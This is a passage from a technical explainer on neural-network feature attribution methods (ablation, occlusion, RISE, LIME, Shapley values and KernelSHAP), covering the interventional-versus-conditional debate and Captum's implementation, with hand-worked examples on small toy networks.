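Using the mean of the data as a baseline gives different scores from averaging over baselines sampled from the data. Suppose the training data for the "maximum" network consists of the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 3) in equal numbers. Relative to (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the input (2, 1) the scores (2, 0). Relative to (1, 3), where the output is 3, it gives about (0.33, −1.33). The second input gets a negative score because its value is lower than in the baseline. Averaging over the two samples gives about (1.17, −0.67), while using the mean input, (0.5, 1.5), as a single baseline gives (0.75, −0.25). The last two pairs both add up to 0.5, so a completeness check cannot distinguish them.

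Sampling baselines reduces the blind spot for any single colour, because a pixel rarely matches every sample. But a background pixel will also differ from most samples, so it can receive credit too. This may be why *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. That paper proposes a competing method, and it is hard to tell from an image whether the background is irrelevant to the model.

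Sundararajan and colleagues suggest checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the output itself. They add that this check is insufficient. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant. The attribution scores would then partly reflect the microscope's features. For text, they replace each word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that zeros can represent an unimportant word because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

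## Methods that change the input and measure the output

Perturbation-based methods change part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Unlike gradient-based methods, they do not need access to the model's internals, so they also work on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, and on models available only through a web service. However, they may need thousands of runs to explain one output.

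### Feature ablation

Feature ablation replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ).

In the "maximum" network at (2, 1), removing x₁ leaves (0, 1) and the output falls from 2 to 1. Removing x₂ leaves (2, 0) and the output stays at 2, so the scores are (1, 0). In the "either" network at (1, 1), removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so the scores are (0, 0). The inputs still matter, because removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Real inputs often contain this kind of redundancy. If a film review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing just one of them may not change a classifier's prediction.

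### Occlusion

Occlusion is ablation with a moving window. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether their classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball visible, the most probable label was "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so strong activity inside a network does not reliably indicate what determines the output.

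The windows usually overlap, and Captum gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contain it. If three windows cover a pixel and lower the output by 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the pixel scores 0.3. Plain background next to an important object therefore gets some attribution, because some windows cover both.

The size of the window also affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 because the maps looked like a good compromise between sharp and smooth. A small square can also miss an object, because the network may still recognise it from the parts that remain visible.

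### Feature permutation

Feature permutation replaces a feature's values by shuffling them among the inputs in a batch, then measures the change in the output or in the model's error. For example, if a batch for the "maximum" network contains (2, 1) and (0, 3), the outputs are 2 and 3. Swapping the x₁ values gives (0, 1) and (2, 3), with outputs 1 and 3. Subtracting these from the original outputs gives x₁ scores of 1 and 0. Swapping the x₂ values gives (2, 3) and (0, 1), with outputs 3 and 1, so x₂ scores −1 and 2.

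Feature permutation uses replacement values from real inputs, but the resulting combinations of values may be unrealistic. An input's scores also depend on the other inputs in its batch, and if all the inputs are identical, every score is zero. According to Captum's documentation, the method gives meaningful results only for a batch of several inputs.

### RISE

The methods above remove one feature or region at a time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many regions at once in random combinations. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is as follows.

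1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask M with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden areas, and run the model.
4. Repeat this N times and compute the score of each pixel j:

Sⱼ ≈ 1/(N·m) × Σₖ F(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖⱼ,

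where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and m is the average value of a mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one well-known classifier, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. They chose a coarse grid because masking each pixel independently would allow far too many masks to sample well, and because scattered tiny changes can affect a classifier's output in odd ways.

If the mask values are only 0 and 1, a pixel's RISE score is the model's average output when that pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. In the "maximum" network with a zero baseline, the two masks that keep x₁ both give an output of 2, so x₁ scores 2. The masks that keep x₂ give 1 and 2, so x₂ scores 1.5. But a third input that the network ignores would score 1.25, the average over all the masks. A positive score by itself is therefore little evidence that the network uses an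 input, and comparing scores within a map is more informative.

For one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" as well as "sheep". The RISE maps linked the "sheep" score to the white sheep and the "cow" score to a black one. Petsiuk and colleagues speculate that the training data contained few black sheep. They also report that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

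### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour around one input.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make N altered copies of the input by removing random parts, such as deleting words or greying out patches. Describe each copy by a list z, in which zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. Run the model on every copy.
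3. Give each copy the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Copies close to the original count most.
4. Select at most K parts with the *lasso*, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Then fit g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores.

The width σ can change the scores a lot. The small networks have only four possible copies, so a program can use them all and keep both features. If each removed input multiplies a copy's weight by w, the fit on "either" gives each input a score of w/(1 + w). The scores are (⅓, ⅓) when w = ½ and (½, ½) when w = 1, where all copies count equally. As w approaches 0, only the nearest copies matter and the scores approach the ablation result of (0, 0). On "maximum", w = ½ gives about (1.33, 0.33).

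Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of which were in the atheism class.

A surrogate of this kind cannot explain some of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. A weighted sum may also fit badly where the model is strongly nonlinear, so they suggest measuring how well it fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

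*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives less weight to altered copies that are further from the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Even with the weights, each run draws different copies, so it seems sensible to run LIME several times and check whether the main features stay the same.

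### Exact and sampled Shapley values

Ablation removes a feature only from the complete input. The Shapley value also considers what the feature adds when other features are missing. Let N be the set of all n features, and let the value function v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the group S are present. For now, the missing features take their baseline values. The score of feature i is

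φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The factor in front is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i.

Two features can be added in two orders. In the "maximum" network, starting with x₁ gives (2, 0) and starting with x₂ gives (1, 1), which again average to (1.5, 0.5). In the "either" network, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (½, ½).

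The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so *Shapley sampling* draws some of them at random. For each sampled order, the program starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes in the output. A feature's score is the average of its credits. The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error halves when the number of sampled orders quadruples.

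If 6 of 10 sampled orders for "maximum" place x₁ first, the scores are (1.6, 0.4) instead of (1.5, 0.5). They still add up to 2, because the changes in each order add up to the full difference from the baseline. So a completeness check, which can expose numerical error in Integrated Gradients, cannot detect sampling error here.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with LIME's kind of regression. Lundberg and Lee dropped the limit on the number of features and found the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy of the input that keeps s of the n features has the weight

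k(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. For 10 features, the weight is 0.1 for a copy that keeps one or nine of them and about 0.0014 for a copy that keeps five. Unlike LIME's weights, these are as high near the empty input as near the complete one.

When s is 0 or n, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the model exactly at the baseline and at the complete input, so its scores satisfy completeness. A program can build these two conditions into the equations or replace infinity with a large number such as a million. *shapr* (2025), the paper on a package for R and Python, describes the second option.

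For the "maximum" network, for example, the regression's scores must add up to 2. The output is 2 for the copy with x₁ alone and 1 for the copy with x₂ alone, so scores of 2 and 1 would fit these copies exactly, but they add up to 3. Least squares subtracts half of the excess from each score and returns (1.5, 0.5).

A similar argument works for any number of features. Take two features i and j, and let T be any group of t features that contains neither.

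- In the best fit, the weighted errors on copies with i but not j must have the same total as those on copies with j but not i. Otherwise, moving a little credit from one feature to the other would improve the fit. It follows that φᵢ − φⱼ is the average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all groups T, with weights k(t + 1).
- Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives an average of the same differences, with weights t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!.
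- Written out, k(t + 1) equals (n − 1)/n times that weight. The constant (n − 1)/n cancels in an average, so both methods give the same gap between any two features. Their scores also have the same total, so every score is the same.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that this equality requires all 2ⁿ copies. In practice, a program samples some of them, so the result is an estimate. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested decision trees with 10 and 100 features and found the regression much more accurate than averaging over a small sample of orders. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weights lead to other known ways of dividing credit.

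### The results side by side

The table compares the perturbation-based scores with the gradient-based ones. The baseline is (0, 0). Complete scores add up to 1 for "either" and 2 for "maximum".

| Method | "Either" at (1, 1) | "Maximum" at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Input × gradient | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | (½, ½) | (2, 0) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (½, ½) | (1.5, 0.5) |
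| Ablation | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| RISE, each input visible half the time | (1, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| LIME, each removal halves the weight | (⅓, ⅓) | (1.33, 0.33) |
| Exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP with all copies | (½, ½) | (1.5, 0.5) |

Ablation matches the gradient on both networks, but the match on "maximum" is a coincidence. At (3, 1) the gradient for x₁ is still 1, while removing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to 1 and gives an ablation score of 2. Input × gradient would give 3 at that point, because it multiplies x₁ by the local slope as if that slope stayed constant down to zero.

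Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions for "either" but different ones for "maximum". Integrated Gradients gives x₂ zero attribution for "maximum" because x₂ never affects the output along the straight line the method follows. The Shapley value gives x₂ a positive attribution because half of the orders add x₂ first, and adding it then raises the output.

LIME's score falls between those of ablation and the Shapley value because it gives more weight to copies close to the complete input. RISE gives higher scores than the other methods because it averages outputs and doesn't subtract the model's output without the feature.

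### Counting model calls, and grouping features

A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels. The counts below for ablation and Shapley sampling follow from Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, which lists how many altered inputs each method runs through the model. These counts exclude the runs on the original input and the baseline.

| Method | 10 features | 50,000 pixels | 50 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
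| Ablation | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Shapley sampling with 100 orders | 1,000 | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, every group once | 1,024 | 2⁵⁰’⁰⁰⁰, a number with over 15,000 digits | about 10¹⁵ |

If the program runs the model once for each group of features and reuses the results, the exact calculation for 10 features takes about as many model calls as sampling 100 orders, so there is little reason to sample. Captum's exact method instead follows every order separately, which by Captum's count takes 10 × 10!, or about 36 million, model calls.

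Even the sampled version would take 83 minutes for a 50,000-pixel picture at 1,000 model calls a second. KernelSHAP lets the user choose the number of copies, but a regression with 50,000 unknown scores needs at least 50,000 copies to have a single solution. Integrated Gradients with 50 points needs 50 forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of pixels.

Users therefore group pixels into segments and remove each segment whole. This also makes the effects easier to measure, since removing a single pixel rarely changes the output noticeably. Occlusion groups pixels by position, with a window of fixed size. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, using a window 64 pixels wide that moved in steps of 8 pixels, which allows 21 × 21 = 441 positions inside the image.

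Grouping inputs changes the scores as well as the amount of computation. On the "either" network, ablating each input separately gives it a score of 0, but ablating both together gives the pair a score of 1. Grouping can therefore reveal effects that separate ablation misses when inputs are redundant.

Shapley values depend on the grouping too. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature scores ⅓. If the user merges the first two into one segment, that segment and the third feature each score ½, so the third feature's score rises although neither the model nor the input has changed. Similarly, a segmentation program that splits a dog in a photo into two segments instead of one can change the score of the ball next to it. A report of segment scores should therefore state how the segments were made.

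### Correlated features and the choice of value function

So far, missing features have taken fixed baseline values. For tabular data, people usually average the output over values drawn from the data instead. If the features are correlated, people must also decide which values to draw. In the two main rules for doing this, X is a random row of the data and x is the input being explained.

- The *interventional* value function keeps the features in S at their values in x and draws the missing ones from the whole data set, whatever the values in S are. Other names for it are "marginal" and "off-manifold".
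- The *conditional* value function averages the output only over cases that share the values in S, so v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]. Other names are "observational" and "on-manifold".

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interventional scores equal the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over all baselines in the data. The two rules agree when the features are independent.

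They disagree in a small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two yes-or-no features are always equal in the data, and each is 1 half the time. For instance, the first might record whether a customer owns a car and the second whether the customer insures one. The model uses only the first, so F = x₁. For a customer with both (1, 1), the calculation is as follows.

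| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

The difference is in the third row. Under the conditional rule, x₂ gets credit even though the model never uses it, because we can infer from a customer's car insurance that the customer owns a car.

Janzing and colleagues consider this credit a mistake. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so the right way to drop a feature is to imagine setting the other inputs by hand while the dropped one varies as usual. In the theory of causation, this gives the interventional rule, which requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the world because it concerns only the program's inputs. Lundberg and Lee had defined their values with the conditional rule and used the interventional one as an approximation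 that was easier to compute. In Janzing and colleagues' view, the interventional rule should have been the definition, and attempts to improve the approximation made matters worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already noted that conditional values can credit a feature the model ignores. They also objected that both rules can give different scores to features the formula treats alike. For example, suppose F = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2, but x₁ is usually 2 and x₂ is usually 1. At (2, 2), x₂ scores higher. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Their reply is convincing, since the scores explain the output's difference from its average and the two features have different averages.

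Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object that the interventional rule combines values from different cases into off-distribution inputs, where a model's behaviour is uncontrolled. The car example shows how much this can matter. The model x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) gives the same output as x₁ for every customer in the data, but it outputs 11 for a customer who owns a car without insuring it, which never happens in the data. At (1, 1) its interventional scores are (3, −2.5), while its conditional scores are still (¼, ¼). The output of 11 might interest a developer looking for faults, but probably not someone who wants to explain decisions about real customers.

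Frye and colleagues also showed that a model can be trained so that the interventional rule fails to detect its dependence on a feature. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional scores remained similar. Other columns can act as proxies for sex, so an auditor who relied on the zero score might miss a remaining bias.

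In another test, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally agreed with one another and made outliers by reversing the first five. They then used both rules to explain a detector that found every outlier. The five reversed features should have had the highest scores. The interventional rule failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional rule failed far less often. This is good evidence for the conditional rule on tasks that depend on correlations. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which gave the conditional rule an advantage it lacks in ordinary use.

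They also found that as a model approaches the best possible one, its conditional scores increasingly describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. In a survey of drug use with 10 yes-or-no features, the conditional scores of one fixed model agreed with scores they obtained by retraining a model on each of the 1,024 groups of features. This makes conditional scores useful for studying the data, but a high score for sex may reflect only that sex is associated with income, and it does not show that the model uses sex.

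In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the conditional and interventional rules the debate over "indirect influence" and find serious difficulties with both. The conditional rule requires a separate model of how the features depend on one another, and the interventional rule relies on off-distribution inputs. The interventional rule suits a developer who wants to know which inputs the program uses, while the conditional rule suits an analyst who wants to know what information a feature carries about the model's output.

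A third option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), counts both a feature's direct effect on the output and its effect through other features it influences in the world. It requires the user to supply knowledge about those influences.

The disagreement has continued. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional rule is consistent with the axioms of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes that rule as standard. Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP uses the interventional rule by default. Two analysts can therefore report different quantities for the same model and input and both call them "Shapley values".

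## How Captum implements the methods

In Captum, each attribution method is a Python class, and nearly all the classes work the same way. The user creates an object from the class, gives it the model, and calls the object's `attribute()` function on an input. For Integrated Gradients this takes two lines:

```
method = IntegratedGradients(model)
scores, delta = method.attribute(x, baselines=x0, target=0, return_convergence_delta=True)
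```

With `DeepLift` in place of `IntegratedGradients`, the same two lines return DeepLIFT scores for the same model, input and baseline.

### The shared interface

According to Captum's *Base Classes* reference page, the attribution object takes a *forward function*, which can be the model itself or any modified version of its forward pass. A user who wants to know why a classifier scored "cat" above "dog" can write a short function that returns the cat logit minus the dog logit, and attribute that difference.

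The main arguments of `attribute()` are these:

- `inputs` is one tensor (PyTorch's name for an array of numbers) or several, and the scores have the same shape. For a model that answers questions about pictures, Kokhlikyan and colleagues pass in both the image and the question, then total the scores for each to see which had more influence on the answer.
- `target` selects the number to explain. A single integer selects the same class for every example, and a list selects a class for each.
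- `baselines` is a single number, a tensor, or one baseline for each input tensor.
- `additional_forward_args` passes the model anything else it needs. These values receive no scores.
- `feature_mask`, for perturbation-based methods, gives every input value a group number. Captum removes all the values in a group together.

If the user leaves out `baselines`, the methods that need a baseline generally use zero, regardless of what zero means in the data. In a table of customers, for example, a zero baseline could represent a person aged 0.

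### Layers, neurons and conductance

The methods in the previous sections score the model's inputs, which Captum calls primary attribution. Most also have a layer version, a neuron version or both. Layer attribution scores the units of a hidden layer by their contribution to the target output. Neuron attribution scores the inputs by their contribution to the value of one hidden unit.

Layer attribution is also the usual way to apply gradient-based methods to text. A language model receives each word or part of a word as an integer, and a gradient with respect to that integer is meaningless. The user instead attributes the output to the layer that turns the integers into embeddings, then adds up the scores within each embedding.

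*Conductance* extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units. It measures how much of the change in output between baseline and input flows through a unit y:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα,

with both slopes taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Captum calls the whole sum layer conductance. A single term, for one input i, is neuron conductance: the credit that input i earns through unit y.

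When α rises by dα, input i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the effects of these changes on y add up to the total change in y. Layer conductance is therefore the slope of the output with respect to y, multiplied by the change in y and summed along the path. Captum uses this form to avoid computing the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every input. If every route from the inputs to the output passes through the layer, the conductances of its units add up to F(x) − F(x′).

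Layer Integrated Gradients and internal influence are easy to confuse with conductance. Layer Integrated Gradients uses a straight path from the layer's activations at the baseline to its activations at the input. Conductance instead moves the input along a straight path and follows the resulting activations, whose own path is usually not straight in a deep network. Internal influence follows the same activation path as conductance but only averages the slope ∂F/∂y, without multiplying by the change in y.

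### The README's network by hand

PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's introductory page (its README) in Python's public package index, demonstrates the library on a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. For the first output, the network computes

h₁ = −4x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃
h₂ = −x₁ + x₃
h₃ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃
F = 1 − 3 ReLU(h₁) − 2 ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₃).

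The baseline is (0, 0, 0), where F = 1. The code fixes the seed and draws two random inputs, approximately (0.2961, 0.5166, 0.2517) and (0.6886, 0.0740, 0.8665).

For the first input, h₁ and h₂ are negative, so only h₃ affects the output. The scores are −2x₁, −3x₂ and −4x₃, or about −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007. These match the printed results for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

For the second input, h₂ is 0.178 and h₃ is 5.065, so two hidden units are active. Each input's score is the sum of its contributions through these two units.

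| Input | Through h₂ | Through h₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.6886 | +1.377 | −1.377 | 0 |
| x₂ = 0.0740 | 0 | −0.222 | −0.222 |
| x₃ = 0.8665 | −1.733 | −3.466 | −5.199 |

The scores add up to −5.421, which takes the output from 1 to −4.421.

x₁ scores zero here because its two sizeable effects cancel. The README's explanation of a zero score, that the feature makes no contribution, therefore describes x₁ poorly. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at −4.421, so ablation would also give it a score of zero. But raising x₁ to 1 makes h₂ negative, which switches off one of the effects and lowers the output to −4.688, so the network does use x₁.

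Neuron conductance separates the two effects. For h₂ its exact values are (1.377, 0, −1.733), the middle column of the table. The README gives (1.3358, 0, −1.6811), which are about 3 per cent too small. It also calls the unit the first neuron, but the code selects index 1, which is the second neuron, h₂, because Python counts from 0.

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input × gradient give the same attributions on this network. The hidden units have no biases, so as the input moves in a straight line from zero, each hidden value grows in proportion to α and never changes sign. The slopes for the second input therefore stay at (0, −3, −6) along the whole path, and their average equals their final value. Each active ReLU has a DeepLIFT multiplier of 1.

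If h₂ had a bias of −0.1, it would be negative for the first 56 per cent of the path. Input × gradient would still give x₁ a score of 0, because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would both give −0.77. Those two always agree when a network has a single layer of ReLUs and is otherwise linear, because DeepLIFT's ratio Δy/Δz then equals the average slope along the path. The README describes DeepLIFT as giving similar scores to Integrated Gradients in less time, but its example is a network of this kind, so the two methods' scores could not have differed.

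Most of Captum's methods that multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, have a `multiply_by_inputs` setting that can remove this factor. Without the factor, Integrated Gradients returns the average slopes, which are (0, −3, −6) for the second input. Black pixels can then get nonzero attributions with a black baseline, but the results measure sensitivity and no longer add up to the change in output.

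The layer methods measure different properties of the same three hidden units. These are the exact values for the second input, calculated by hand.

| Captum class | What it measures | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `LayerActivation` | value of the unit | −4.71 | 0.18 | 5.07 |
| `InternalInfluence` | average slope of the output with respect to the unit | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| `LayerConductance` | contribution to the change in output | 0 | −0.36 | −5.07 |

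h₁ looks almost as important as h₃ when measured by activation, but its ReLU blocks it completely. Internal influence ranks h₂ first, although its value hardly moves. Only conductance identifies h₃ as the source of nearly all the change.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied layer conductance to a small model of Boston house prices and found that the scores of the units in its last linear layer agreed with the learned weights. When a unit feeds the output directly, its conductance is its weight times the change in its value. The formula therefore guarantees some of the agreement, which makes the result weaker support for the method than it may seem.

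### The convergence delta

The second value that `attribute()` can return is the *convergence delta*, which measures how far the scores are from completeness:

delta = (a₁ + … + aₙ) − (F(x) − F(x′)).

For Integrated Gradients on the toy network, the README prints deltas smaller than 0.0000005, which are rounding error. The deltas for layer conductance are larger. For the second input, the README prints scores of −0.3488 for h₂ and −4.9638 for h₃, while the exact values are about −0.3558 and −5.0652. The printed scores add up to −5.3126 instead of −5.4210, and the difference is the delta of 0.1084.

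Both printed scores and the score for the first input are 2 per cent too small, which is the share of one step out of the default 50. A likely cause is the baseline, where all three hidden values are exactly 0. If the program takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, the first step adds nothing. A rerun may print a smaller delta because, according to *Layer Attribution*, Captum's reference page for these classes, the default is now Gauss–Legendre integration, which never samples the two ends of the path.

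Gauss–Legendre integration spaces its points unevenly and gives them different weights, which makes it very accurate for smooth functions. The slope of a ReLU network jumps, so this accuracy isn't guaranteed there. On the "either" network from earlier, 50 evenly spaced points give each input a score of 0.48, while 50 Gauss–Legendre points give exactly 0.5. The result is exact partly by luck, because the points lie symmetrically around the middle of the path, where that network's slope changes. Captum also offers four versions of the evenly spaced sum.

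Users can raise `n_steps` to add steps when a delta is too large. Whether it is too large depends on the size of the change being explained. A delta of 0.1 is 2 per cent of the change in the toy network's output, but it would be half of a 0.2 change in a probability.

A small delta means that the scores add up to the right total, but the individual scores can still be wrong. In the second example, giving all −5.421 to x₁ would also produce a delta of zero. The delta can be small even if the baseline is unsuitable.

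The delta is even less informative for methods that add noise. The README runs GradientSHAP on the toy network with four noisy samples and gets (−0.1542, −1.6229, −1.5835) for the first input. The score for x₁ is about a quarter of its Integrated Gradients score. The three scores add up to −3.361, which is 0.21 away from the actual change of −3.149, yet none of the printed deltas is larger than 0.041. These numbers are consistent only if Captum compares each noisy copy's scores with the output for that copy, not for the original input. A user therefore cannot tell from the deltas that four samples were too few.

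Captum's delta function accepts scores from any method, including saliency, which was not designed to satisfy completeness, so a large delta does not always indicate an error.

### Hooks, batches and noise

Captum reads and changes values inside a model through *hooks*, functions that PyTorch runs whenever data or a gradient passes a chosen point in the network, so the user doesn't have to rewrite the model. Layer methods use hooks to record activations. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and DeepLIFT use them to replace the gradient at nonlinear units during the backward pass.

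DeepLIFT works as follows.

1. Captum puts the input and the baseline into one batch and runs the model on both together.
2. In the backward pass, each nonlinear unit has its values for both halves of the batch, so the program can apply the Rescale rule. By default it counts any Δz smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ as too small to divide by.
3. At the input, it multiplies the result by x − x′.

Captum has to remove its hooks after an attribution. Before version 0.3.0, an error during an attribution could leave them attached, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the project's release notes. Leftover hooks like DeepLIFT's would keep changing the model's gradients.

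Integrated Gradients runs the model on many points between the baseline and the input. By default, Captum processes them all in one batch for speed, which can exhaust a GPU's memory. With 2,990 steps, the copies of one 224 by 224 colour photograph take up about 1.8 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number, before the network has computed anything. The `internal_batch_size` argument splits the work into chunks that run one after another. Layer conductance needs chunks of at least two points per example, presumably because it uses the change in each unit from one point to the next.

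By default, perturbation-based methods may use only a little of the GPU at a time. Raising the `perturbations_per_eval` setting can increase GPU use by running several altered copies of a small input in one batch.

Captum implements SmoothGrad and VarGrad through a class called `NoiseTunnel`, which the user wraps around another method. The user then chooses SmoothGrad, VarGrad or a third option that averages the squared scores and so loses their signs.

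The README applies SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, using four noisy copies of the input and a noise standard deviation of 0.02. The score for x₁ in the first example changes from −0.592 to −0.457, a surprisingly large change for so little noise. The reason is probably that h₂ is only just inactive for that input, at −0.044. If the noise makes h₂ positive in one copy, the two effects of x₁ cancel in that copy, so its score there becomes zero and the average over the four copies becomes about −0.44.

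### What the methods cost

The table gives the cost of explaining one example, based on the comparison matrix from Captum.

| Method | Inputs run through the model | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input × gradient, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT | 1 (DeepLIFT also runs the baseline) | yes |
| Integrated Gradients, layer conductance, internal influence | one per step, 50 by default | yes |
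| GradientSHAP | one per noisy sample | yes |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | one per baseline | yes |
| Feature ablation | one per feature or group | no |
| Shapley sampling | features × sampled orders | no |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. The matrix lists its compute in steps. This must be a mistake, because the method has no steps and the README describes one calculation for each pair of input and baseline. `NoiseTunnel` multiplies the compute of the method it wraps by the number of noisy copies, so 10 copies with 50-step Integrated Gradients need 500 forward and backward passes.

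In 2020, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured two of the methods on VGG19, an image classifier, using one photograph and GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

| GPUs | Integrated Gradients, 2,990 steps | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.62 s | 140.4 s |
| 4 | 26.41 s | 38.39 s |
| 8 | 15.06 s | 22.02 s |

With eight GPUs instead of one, ablation ran 6.4 times as fast and Integrated Gradients 2.8 times as fast. The table doesn't show which method is faster in ordinary use, because the experiment ran Integrated Gradients with about 60 times the default number of steps. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the default 50 would take about 0.7 seconds on one GPU. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also don't report how many features or groups they ablated, and ablation's running time depends almost entirely on that number.

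### Limits of the implementations

DeepLIFT has the most restrictions. Captum's reference page *DeepLift* lists only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. The class also supports only a fixed list of nonlinear functions. It cannot access the functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, so users have to build a custom version from parts it can access.

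The way a model is written also affects the scores. In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a module, which is a named component of the network, or a plain function call. Captum attaches its hooks to modules, so they don't cover function calls. An operation without a hook keeps its ordinary slope in the backward pass, and the scores may not add up. The convergence delta will often reveal this problem.

The source code on Captum's website has new rules for many function calls, including multiplication, matrix multiplication, max pooling and the softmax. A user's installed version may be older, so it is worth checking that it has these rules before relying on them. When two varying quantities are multiplied, the new rule assigns each its average effect over the two orders in which they can change. In the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2), it gives (2, 2) instead of (4, 4), which has the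 correct sum of 4.

The rule for the larger of two quantities works in the same way. It gives (1.5, 0.5) if a programmer writes the "maximum" network with PyTorch's maximum function, whereas Rescale gives (2, 0) for the network written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The two programs return the same output for every input, so this is another case where DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network is written.

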